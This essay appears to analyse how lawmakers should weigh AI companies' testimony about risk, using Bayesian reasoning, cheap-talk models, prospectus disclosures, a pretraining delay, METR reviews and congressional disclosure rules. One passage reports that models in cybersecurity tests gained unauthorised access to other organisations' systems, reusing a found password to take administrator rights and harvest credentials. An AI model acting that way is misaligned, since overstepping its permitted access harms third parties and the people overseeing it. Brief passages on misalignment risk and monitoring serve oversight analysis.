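The exception is that a listener can rationally become less confident in a claim after hearing it, if the witness is more likely to make it when it is false. Suppose a company's lawyers order silence whenever its tests go badly, but the company talks freely about danger when it has nothing to hide. If it warns with probability 0.3 when the risk is high and 0.6 when it is low, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and its warning should lower the regulator's estimate of the probability that the risk is high from 10% to about 5%.

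*The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) studies a similar reversal in elections, where negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens a voter's good opinion of him. Other researchers have sometimes attributed this to motivated reasoning, but the paper describes situations in which a rational voter would react the same way.

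A weak case from a well-resourced advocate can also have this effect. If a lobbyist has had a year and a large budget to find evidence for his view and brings the committee one poor study, better evidence probably doesn't exist. In both examples, the listener needs to know something specific about how the witness decides what to say. An ordinary interest in raising alarm is not enough, because it makes a witness more likely to warn whether the risk is high or low. As long as real danger makes him even slightly more likely to warn, the ratio stays above 1.

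### What a biased expert can credibly say

Unlike the adviser in the example, who can only say "high" or "low", real experts can choose any words they like, and they choose them knowing that the listener will discount what they say. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much information an expert can still convey under these conditions, and it became the standard account of cheap talk.

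In a simple version of the model, an expert knows a number t, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It can stand for how strict a rule the regulator would want if she knew everything the expert knows, with 0 for no rule and 1 for a total ban. She hears his message and then picks a strictness, y. Her loss is (y − t)², so she wants y to match t. His loss is (y − t − b)², so he always wants a rule stricter than her ideal by an amount b, his bias. She knows b but not t.

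He cannot credibly report the exact number. If she believed whatever he said, then with b = 0.1 and t = 0.5 he would say 0.6, to get the rule he prefers. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so he would add 0.2, and so on.

He can, however, give her a rough idea. With b = 0.1, he can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". Her best choice is the middle of the range she hears, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". If he knows that t is exactly 0.3, he wants a strictness of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. If t is 0.25, he wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so he truthfully says "below". If t is 0.35, he wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so he truthfully says "above". She can believe him because he never gains by lying.

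A boundary in the middle of the scale would not work. She would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and an expert who knew that t was 0.45 would want 0.55. That is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so he would falsely say "above 0.5".

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the general rule that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, the ranges must differ by 0.4, so two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the scale. A third range is impossible because, even if the lowest had no length, the other two would need lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. With b = 0.25, two ranges would have to differ by 1, so the lower one would have no length. At that bias or above, the expert's claim conveys no information, and the regulator does best to ignore it and choose 0.5.

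The lower range is shorter, so an expert who leans towards strictness conveys more information when he says that little regulation is needed, which is again a statement against interest. In *Lecture 4*, a set of notes from another MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) remarks that an expert with this bias should naturally be able to "confess" that t is as low as it can be.

On average, the expert's bias doesn't get him the stricter rule he wants, because the regulator allows for it. The bias only makes his advice vaguer, which hurts both of them. Wolitzky shows that his expected loss equals hers plus b², an amount he can't change by wording his advice differently. Vague advice is still useful. With b = 0.1, the two-way message cuts the regulator's average squared error by 63%, from about 0.083 to 0.031.

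The model assumes that there is one expert, that the disagreement runs along a single scale, and that the regulator knows exactly how biased the expert is. But she can sometimes learn more from several experts with opposed interests, and she rarely knows the exact bias of someone testifying about AI. Wolitzky also points out that the model always has an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores everything the expert says. The expert then has no reason to choose his words carefully, so she is right to ignore him. A legislature that treats all AI testimony as lobbying could therefore end up with careless testimony that deserves to be treated that way.

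A bias large enough to make testimony uninformative is plausible. A b of 0.25 is a quarter of the distance from no rule to a total ban, and someone who wants to halt AI development could easily disagree with a moderate regulator by that much. So could an investor who wants no new rules, since the model is symmetric. The regulator may be unable to learn anything from either one's unsupported claims, even if both are well informed.

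### Evidence that anyone can check

A witness can avoid this problem by offering evidence that the listener can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into two families. One is cheap talk, and in the other, people can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can verify whatever they disclose.

When information is verifiable, even silence can be informative. Suppose four developers have each tested a model, and none of them can fake the result. The one with the best result publishes it. The regulator now expects the other three results to be worse than average, so the second-best developer publishes to avoid being grouped with the rest, and the third-best follows for the same reason. Only the developer with the worst result stays silent, and the regulator can infer that its result was the worst. This inference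 fails if the regulator doesn't know that the tests took place, as is often the case with AI companies' internal research.

The weight of checkable evidence does not depend on who presents it. Suppose the owner of the audit firm gives the regulator a test result, and an independent laboratory replicates it. If such a result has probability 0.8 when the risk is high and 0.1 when it is low, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the regulator's estimate that the risk is high rises from 10% to 47%. It would rise by the same amount if a charity or a rival had brought her the result. If the owner based his warning entirely on this test, she should give the warning no further weight, because that would count the same evidence twice.

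Most testimony mixes claims that are easy to check with claims that are hard to check. In a few minutes, a chief executive might cite a published study, describe an internal experiment and predict what models will do in 2030. A committee can read the study and judge it on its merits. It can ask for the experiment's data, and should treat the result as the executive's word until it gets them. It should apply the full discount to the prediction, except for any reasoning it can follow for itself.

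A witness's stake in the outcome still matters because it may affect which studies he leaves out. The remedy is to look for those studies, since discounting the ones he cited would not reveal them.

### Witnesses who share a source

When two witnesses warn the regulator, she can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the witnesses are independent, meaning that if she already knew whether the risk was high, hearing one would not help her predict what the other would say. Two independent witnesses with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 9, which raises her estimate of the probability that the risk is high from 10% to 50%. If the second witness only repeats what the first told him, the combined ratio is still 3, and her estimate should rise only to 25%.

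Even partial copying between witnesses can greatly reduce how much a second warning adds. Suppose each witness warns with probability 0.6 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low, but half the time the second repeats whatever the first said. Once the first has warned, the second will warn with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. The second warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33. The combined ratio is 4, compared with 3 for one warning and 9 for two independent warnings. A regulator who initially put the probability of high risk at 10% would raise it to 31%.

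Errors of this kind grow quickly with the number of advisers. If twenty independent advisers each had the audit-firm owner's ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be more than 3,300 and would make her 99.7% sure that the risk was high. If all twenty worked for the same firm and had read the same report, she should be closer to 14% sure. The 1,200 AI workers who signed the statement on pacing in July 2026 were between these extremes. They worked for several companies and on different systems, but they read many of the same papers and could see that colleagues were signing.

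Agreement among people who share a stake is weaker evidence, just as it is among people who share a source. Ten start-up investors might each study a bill separately and all call it unnecessary because they would all lose money from it. In that case, their agreement is mostly evidence of how the bill would affect their finances.

A committee choosing witnesses may therefore do better with a biased person who knows something new than with a like-minded one who repeats what it has already heard. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models this choice for a political leader. One adviser shares her politics but knows less or may only repeat what she can learn elsewhere, while the other is better informed and more biased. In some cases, when the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader should drop the like-minded one to keep the informed one truthful. If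 the bias grows further, she should replace the informed adviser.

### Where the likelihoods come from

The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows the true likelihoods for any real witness. To measure them, a researcher would need many cases in which the witness spoke and the truth later came out. A weather forecaster builds such a record within months, but an executive who warns of an AI catastrophe may never have faced a comparable question. People also still disagree about whether the executive's earlier warnings were right.

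The result is sensitive to guesses about false alarms. In the example, the audit-firm owner had a 0.6 probability of warning when the risk is low. His warning should raise the regulator's estimate to 25% if the true figure is 0.3, but to only 11% if it is 0.8. A regulator who dislikes his conclusion can pick the higher figure. She can guard against this by choosing her figures before he speaks and using the same ones for a witness she likes who has a similar stake.

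When she doesn't know whether a witness's stake favors warning or reassurance, she should average the likelihoods. An adviser who is equally likely to be the audit-firm owner or the chip maker's executive, who has the opposite stake, would warn with probability 0.65 if the risk is high (halfway between 0.9 and 0.4) and 0.35 if it is low (halfway between 0.6 and 0.1). The likelihood ratio is about 1.9, and his warning raises her estimate to 17%, so she shouldn't ignore him just because she doesn't know which stake he has.

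People do seem to discount interested claims without doing these calculations. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2011) compared readers' voting intentions before and after their newspaper endorsed a candidate in the 2000 or 2004 US presidential election. In a working paper, Knight and Chiang (2008) estimated each newspaper's political leaning from who owned it and whom its readers already supported. They put the probability that the New York Times would endorse a Democrat in 2000 at 90%, and estimated that its endorsement of Al Gore won over less than 1% of its readers, compared with about 3% for surprising endorsements by the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times.

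Knight and Chiang repeated the analysis with moderate readers only, because readers of a liberal newspaper might have been hard to move simply because most of them already supported Gore. The effect was stronger among moderates. They also tested whether an endorsement had any influence beyond what its credibility could explain, and found none. The evidence is not overwhelming, since the main result lost statistical significance when they estimated each newspaper's leaning from local residents' politics instead of its readers'. Newspaper readers also have an easier task than legislators, because they see the same newspaper every day, whereas a senator may meet a witness once.

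Laboratory evidence is less encouraging. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, had 201 people guess the colour of a ball with help from one of two biased experts. The "blue" expert told the truth if he knew the colour and said "blue" if he didn't, so if he said "red", the ball was red. Even then, at least one participant in seven guessed blue in every version of the game. Participants also reacted too strongly when an expert said what his bias would predict. If legislators behave the same way, they give too much weight to testimony that serves the witness's interests and too little to testimony that goes against them.

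### Acting on a discounted warning

A low probability that the risk is high can still justify action. Ignoring other considerations, the regulator should take a precaution when that probability, multiplied by the loss the precaution would avoid if the risk is high, exceeds the precaution's cost.

Suppose delaying the model for more tests would cost $1 billion and, if the risk is high, avoid a loss of $20 billion. The delay is then worthwhile if the probability that the risk is high exceeds 5%. After the audit-firm owner's warning, the policymaker puts that probability at about 14%, so the delay would avoid an expected loss of about $2.9 billion and she should order it. But her earlier estimate of 10% already justified the delay, so his warning doesn't affect her decision, and arguing about his motives would waste the committee's time. Only reassurance from him could change her decision, because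 it would lower her estimate below 5%.

If the delay cost $2.4 billion, the threshold would be 12% and his warning would change her decision. At $6 billion the threshold would be 30%, and she would need to hear the warning from someone without a stake. A witness's conflict of interest therefore matters more or less depending partly on what lawmakers are considering. It matters little for a cheap measure such as incident reporting, and much more for a halt to development.

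A precaution usually prevents only part of the feared loss. If the tests would catch only half of the dangerous models, the delay avoids $10 billion on average when the risk is high, and the threshold doubles to 10%. A catastrophe costing $10 trillion, however, would justify a fully effective $1 billion precaution at a probability of just 0.01%. Discounting the warning could never bring the regulator's estimate that low, because her prior is 10% even if she ignores the warning entirely. The decision would then depend on her prior and the size of the loss, so a witness who wanted the precaution would do better to exaggerate the loss than the probability.

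Opponents of a regulation can overstate its cost, because the company that would have to comply usually supplies the estimate. If a committee discounts an executive's view of the danger but accepts his figure for the cost of compliance, it has adjusted for his conflict of interest in only one of the two estimates.

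## Checking testimony against what companies do

A senator who can't tell how far to discount a developer's warning can look at how the developer behaves. Some conduct is a costly signal, meaning that someone who did not believe the claim would lose too much by acting that way.

Suppose a developer tells the Senate that its next model may be dangerous, then delays the model. Suppose also that looking responsible is worth $500 million to the company in goodwill from regulators and customers. If the delay costs $100 million, a company that privately thinks the model is safe still gains $400 million, so senators learn little from the delay. If the delay costs $2 billion, the same company would lose $1.5 billion by pretending, so a company that delays anyway probably believes the delay will prevent something worse.

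A committee rarely knows either figure. Even when the cost is plainly high, the conduct is evidence only that the speaker is sincere, not that she is right, because selection and motivated reasoning can mislead a sincere executive.

Testimony deserves less weight when a company's conduct contradicts it, but only if a sincere person would have acted differently. Training larger models while warning of catastrophe is not by itself a reason to discount the warning, because executives who believe it may also fear losing ground to less careful rivals. The executives' position on rules that bind every developer is more revealing, because that fear gives them no reason to oppose such rules unless the rivals are abroad and the rules don't apply to them.

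### Bills and campaign money

Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for restraint or oversight in September 2026. But two days after Amodei's essay, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the three men's companies disagreed about regulation. OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical and said the talks risked letting the industry police itself.

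OpenAI may have given its support because it wanted weak rules, or because it preferred a modest law that could pass to a strict one that couldn't. Altman had urged Congress in June to reject mandatory approval of new models, which makes the first explanation more likely. A committee could test that explanation by asking which amendments OpenAI had sought. Anthropic's scepticism matches what Amodei says in public. Karpf argues that it would also suit a company that already runs most of the tests a strict law would require.

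Anthropic has come to support stricter regulation. In 2024 Amodei argued against detailed rules in his letter on California's SB 1047. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has long advocated risk assessments for models on sale, and links to a site about SB 53, a later California law. He now wants Congress to require such assessments for internal training runs too, and to let the government block those runs. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he also wants states to remain free to go further than a federal law.

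Karpf predicted that Amodei would revise his proposals whenever they constrained Anthropic. So far the proposals have become stricter, but a company risks little by asking for a law until Congress is close to passing it. Anthropic's lobbying on a bill with these provisions would be much better evidence.

Campaign donations are harder to interpret. Constantin (2026), summarising a Politico report in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, writes that the AI industry gave heavily to elect Donald Trump on the promise that he would leave the technology alone. By June 2026, executives at leading developers were asking for formal regulation. The government had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. The executives called this improvised approach more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed.

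Anyone who funded deregulation while telling Congress that AI needed strict oversight would need to explain the inconsistency. To identify such people, a committee would need to match each donation to the person testifying, because the industry does not testify as a single witness and many of the donors were billionaires giving their own money. The executives' change of mind is also poor evidence that they fear AI, since the complaint Constantin describes is about unpredictable government, and a company can want clear rules for the same reason it wants clear tax law.

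AI interests also funded rival political committees in 2025 and 2026. The size of a donation is seldom good evidence of a company's sincerity, because even a large one can be small relative to revenue. At the annual rate of $65 billion that Anthropic reportedly reached in August, $50 million is less than seven hours of revenue. Lawmakers can learn more from which candidates the money helps or hurts. If a company asks for licensing at a hearing and then pays to defeat candidates who support licensing, its donations are better evidence of what it wants than its testimony is. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous its executives think AI is.

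### What a company tells its investors

To sell shares to the American public, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which includes a prospectus describing the business and its risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement was false about something important or left out something they needed to know, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show they took reasonable care.

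Most policy advocacy carries no such risk. Lying to a congressional committee can be a crime, but a prosecutor must prove that the witness knew the statement was false, which is very hard when the statement is a forecast.

The sums at stake in a prospectus are large. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, the company and some existing shareholders offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion in total at the middle of the range. If an undisclosed danger became known and the shares lost a third of that value, buyers could claim roughly $20 billion. The threat of lawsuits matters more because the US Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for a prospectus's accuracy.

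Companies face this liability for leaving risks out and hardly ever for including them, so their lawyers list nearly every risk they can think of. A risk's absence from a prospectus can therefore be more informative than its presence. Suppose the lawyers would list a danger with probability 0.99 if it were serious and 0.9 if it were remote. The likelihood ratio for a listed danger is then 1.1, so a regulator who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was serious should raise her estimate only to about 11% on seeing it listed. If it were missing, the ratio would be 0.1 and her estimate should fall to about 1%.

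The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually long, at 69,800 words against 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But length is a poor measure of danger, since the next longest section in that comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers that nobody expects to cause a global catastrophe. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, or 28%. SpaceX, a rival in AI, had 38 out of more than 250, or at most about 15%.

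The filing's content is more unusual than its length. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). This broadly matches what Amodei says elsewhere in public, though he has been more specific there, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The passages Nolan quotes give little support to the criticism that Amodei frightens lawmakers while reassuring investors. Fear of shareholder lawsuits is also unlikely to explain the warning about extinction, because no shareholders would survive to sue.

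Specific admissions deserve more weight than general warnings. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and viewed someone's personal information. A lawyer would not add an incident like this as a precaution if it had not happened. Companies also have a legal reason to report these events plainly, because American courts have sometimes found it misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred.

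The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the document much less candid. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. By his reading, the company told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. It also said it would lose to rivals if it failed to "close the loop", meaning use AI to build better AI.

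Five weeks after that last statement, Amodei's November essay called for a legal speed limit on automating AI research and said it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their successors with no human involvement. He also told the public that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Investors had read that Anthropic must automate research to survive, while the public read that it makes sacrifices to stay safe. The accounts are compatible if Anthropic wants to automate research up to some limit and wants the law to set that limit for everyone, so a committee should ask where the limit is.

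The amendments show how the wording changed as the share sale approached. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI improves. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces three statements about it:

| Document | Anthropic's position on the threshold |
|---|---|
| First amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" it |
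| System card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| Second amended prospectus, 10 November | The company has met it, judging by expected future models and its overall progress |

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Zinner points out that both November statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. Still, someone who read only the system card would have been less alarmed than someone who read only the prospectus. An investor who lost money because Anthropic had hidden its expectations could sue, but a legislator who relied on the system card would have no similar remedy. Lawmakers who receive a developer's safety documents should therefore read its securities filings as well.

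OpenAI filed its own S-1 confidentially in June 2026, sending the draft to the regulator but not the public, so no such comparison was possible at the time. The company said it had not decided when to go public, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Once OpenAI publishes a version, senators can compare its list of dangers with the single line about "new risk areas" in Altman's 2025 testimony.

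### The six-week delay

In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and saying that no security incident prompted it.

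The delay could cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion in revenue if the next model would raise revenue by 20% and its release slips by the full six weeks. This estimate uses Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. Nolan (2026) also reports, in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, that dozens of technical employees had already moved indefinitely to alignment, security and related tasks, and that more than 100 others, including senior leaders, were following from the teams that build models. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought these transfers showed that the announcement was more than a delay. The transfers may well be a bigger sacrifice than the delay, because experienced researchers are scarce and the moves have no end date.

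The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, were less impressed by the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly understates the effect. The estimate is low because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and will start the January training run with those improved methods.

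The forecasters want to know how much time the public gains, while a senator judging Amodei's sincerity needs to know how much Anthropic loses. A company could lose over $1 billion in sales and still delay the danger by only a few days. But a company whose research falls only three days behind has also given up little of its lead. If Lifland is right, the delay mainly reduces Anthropic's revenue and does much less harm to its position in the race, which weakens Amodei's description of it as very substantial.

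Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A founder with $14 billion in shares, the figure reported in October, would have gained about $1 billion on paper, so it isn't clear that the announcement was a sacrifice. However, Nolan reports rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and these may have moved the price. Amodei also couldn't have been sure how investors would react, and whether the announcement was a costly signal depends on what he expected to lose when he decided.

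He did have reason to expect political benefits. Lotz notes that power was about to shift in Washington and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Safety researchers had recently broken with the company, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared it was not a safe AI developer. The more Anthropic stood to gain from looking careful, the more it would have to lose from a delay for the delay to be evidence of sincere concern.

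Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether the pause was real. A company that has just finished pretraining one set of models often spends the next weeks refining them, so it could present a routine gap in its schedule as restraint. Jacob Young replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's stock market listing adds some protection, because shareholders could sue if a deliberately false announcement moved the share price. An outside evaluator with access to the company's training schedule could settle the question by checking whether the run had been due to start in November.

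Anthropic's other new commitment may do more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Estimates of what such waits would achieve are much larger than the estimate for the pretraining delay:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later (Lifland) |
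| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later (Lifland) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | The same milestones about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later (Lifland) |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion about a year later (Larsen and Dean) |

The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) by Larsen and Dean, who also work at the AI Futures Project. Under their plan, developers would report how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the reports. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their similar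 results are not independent confirmation. If that model is wrong about how quickly AI will speed up research, all these figures are wrong. The model's makers also want AI research paused as soon as possible and would be unlikely to call six weeks enough, though they did call the essay a step in the right direction.

Amodei wrote in a September essay, quoted by Gould and Bostock, that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, nothing Anthropic has done alone comes close to adding that much time. The 14-day wait is still consistent with a sincere fear of falling behind, since a company with that fear would adopt a short wait itself and ask for a law imposing a long one on everyone. A cynical company would do the same if it expected Congress to do nothing.

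Anthropic could not easily blame shareholders if it dropped these commitments. Its founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board.

### METR's reviews

A developer's conduct can show what it believes, but someone has to check the evidence to see whether the belief is justified. METR has checked Anthropic's evidence twice since the review of May 2026. Its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and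 said the report was "far from adequate" to rule out misalignment confidently.

A senator who heard only that an independent evaluator had agreed with Anthropic would be misled, because agreement based on models' limited capabilities stops applying as the models improve. A witness who cites the review in 2027 will probably be citing an assessment of models that Anthropic has replaced.

In November METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is short of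 the doubling in Anthropic's safety policy, which may be why the company based its announcement five days later on future models rather than current ones.

The August report was too reassuring, as one would expect if Anthropic's stake had influenced it. But a report can also go out of date quickly when progress is speeding up, and the company made a more alarming statement to investors soon afterwards.

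METR had access to internal data when it made its estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, since a description of how AI speeds up research might help others do the same, but the redaction means readers have to take METR's word for the conclusion. In the October review, examples withheld from the public had made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so access can make an evaluator's verdict harsher as well as more favorable.

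METR has a stake in keeping that access, so its criticism of Anthropic goes against its own interest and deserves more weight than its agreement. By that standard, the most credible part of the October review is the finding that the report was inadequate, and the least credible is METR's best guess that the risk was low. But the reason METR gave for that guess was unflattering to Anthropic's safety work.

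Kokotajlo and his co-authors brought their forecasts forward after METR published the estimate of acceleration, and now think AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers during 2027. If METR, Kokotajlo and Anthropic all told the Senate that progress was accelerating, senators would hear an evaluator, a critic and a developer agree, but all three would be relying heavily on data from inside one company.

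### Making outside review routine

Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 to turn such reviews into regular audits. An auditor would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. Developers would have to give auditors access to training processes, governance records and staff. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions no longer held, so a company could not cite an old review of a weaker model.

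The proposal includes several protections against auditors becoming dependent on the developer. Auditors would disclose their financial interests and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry in either direction. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. A body modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The proposal doesn't settle how auditors should be paid, but it calls for urgent research into ways of paying them that make them less reliant on the companies they check.

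Audits could also make redactions less of a problem. Under the plan, the public might see only a summary, but the full report would go to the company's board and in some cases to regulators. Legislators would still have to trust someone, but it could be an official who had seen the evidence and didn't need the developer's permission to see more.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor relies on what the company provides. They describe the lowest level as the highest that current practice reaches, and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. When an executive testifies that outside experts have reviewed a model, a committee should therefore ask what the experts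 could see and what they had to take on trust.

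## Disclosure and recusal rules, and what experiments show about them

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to disclose their financial interests before anyone relies on their findings. Congress requires much less of its witnesses. Those who testify before the US House of Representatives must disclose some of the money they receive from governments and certain positions they hold, but not shares they own, and Senate witnesses generally don't have to disclose anything.

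### What a House witness must reveal

The House's "Truth in Testimony" rule requires witnesses who don't represent a government to submit a CV and list any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing (Congressional Research Service, *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*, 2025). The list must include amounts, cover the past 36 months, and extend to any organisation the witness represents. Witnesses must also say whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The House added this requirement in January 2021 (Responsible Statecraft, 2021).

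The rule doesn't cover shares, salaries or private grants. A university researcher must list a $300,000 federal grant to study AI, but a developer's chief executive with $1 billion in company shares need only declare his position. A campaigner whose organisation depends on a donor worried that AI could cause human extinction doesn't have to mention the donor. Most of the money at stake in AI testimony is private, so the rule misses financial reasons to raise alarm about AI or to offer reassurance.

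Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified to the House Homeland Security Committee in December 2025 about AI-enabled cyberattacks. On the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025), he named Anthropic as the organisation he represented and answered "N/A" to the question about fiduciary roles. That answer may well be correct, since the rule's examples of fiduciaries don't include ordinary employees. The form has no space for shareholdings, so committee members could see from it that he worked for Anthropic but not what financial stake, if any, he had in the company.

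Graham also wrote that Anthropic had received no federal grants or contracts related to "this subject matter", which he described as AI-enabled cyber threats and a Chinese espionage campaign that the company had disrupted. The hearing's title was broader, covering quantum computing, AI and cloud services. His answer might have been the same for the broader subject, but a witness who defines the subject narrowly has less to disclose. Graham did voluntarily disclose two unpaid agreements under which American and British government institutes test Anthropic's models.

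Committees can add their own questions. The Foreign Affairs Committee, for example, asks about foreign payments that a witness is still negotiating. Forms also vary in how much detail they require. Ramzanali (2025) only had to tick yes or no on fiduciary roles in the Energy and Commerce Committee's form, *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, whereas Graham's form asked for the organisations' names. A professor who ticked "yes" on the first form would disclose a tie without naming the company.

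The fiduciary question can still reveal company ties that academics might not otherwise disclose. Casper and colleagues found that some academics who co-wrote a paper on AI policy had not disclosed such ties. A professor who is also a director of an AI company would have to declare that role to a House committee, even if she testified only for herself.

### Speaking only for oneself

Witnesses who say they represent only themselves can usually avoid disclosing their employer's funding. Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress* reports that 90 of the 137 think-tank witnesses who had appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee since 2021 had done so. The article quotes an adviser to the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, calling this "a way of sidestepping transparency".

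Witnesses don't always choose whether they testify as individuals or for their employers. A spokesman for the House Rules Committee told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, that the duty to disclose depends on how the committee words its invitation. If the committee invites an expert as an individual, she need not disclose her employer's funding. Yet members will usually introduce her by her job title, and her employer's reputation will add weight to what she says.

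Compliance with the rule has also been poor. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* examined the forms of nongovernmental witnesses before three House committees between 2016 and 2018. About 10% of witnesses at Foreign Affairs and 26% at Appropriations had not filed one. At Armed Services, 77% had no form online, though the committee said it had received some that it never posted. One witness learned that her think tank had taken Turkish money and tried to correct her form, but subcommittee staff told her this was unnecessary and impossible. POGO found no penalty for breaking the rule beyond possible criticism from a member on the House floor.

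Those figures are old and don't concern AI, but people still complained about weak enforcement in late 2024. A resolution introduced in November 2021 would have barred witnesses from testifying if they knowingly misreported, according to Legilist (2021). But it would also have narrowed the fiduciary question to organisations that took money from certain foreign sources, so the rule would have revealed less about American companies. The House didn't adopt the resolution.

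The House Armed Services Committee already asks witnesses about funding from military contractors. At a hearing on drones, a witness from the Hudson Institute disclosed money from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics. A committee holding hearings on AI could ask witnesses about funding from AI developers, chip makers, investors and the foundations that pay for safety research.

### The Senate

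The House rule doesn't bind Senate committees, where Altman gave his best-known testimony in 2023 and 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) describes how witnesses submit written statements and answer questions, but mentions no duty to disclose conflicts of interest. It adds that most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation.

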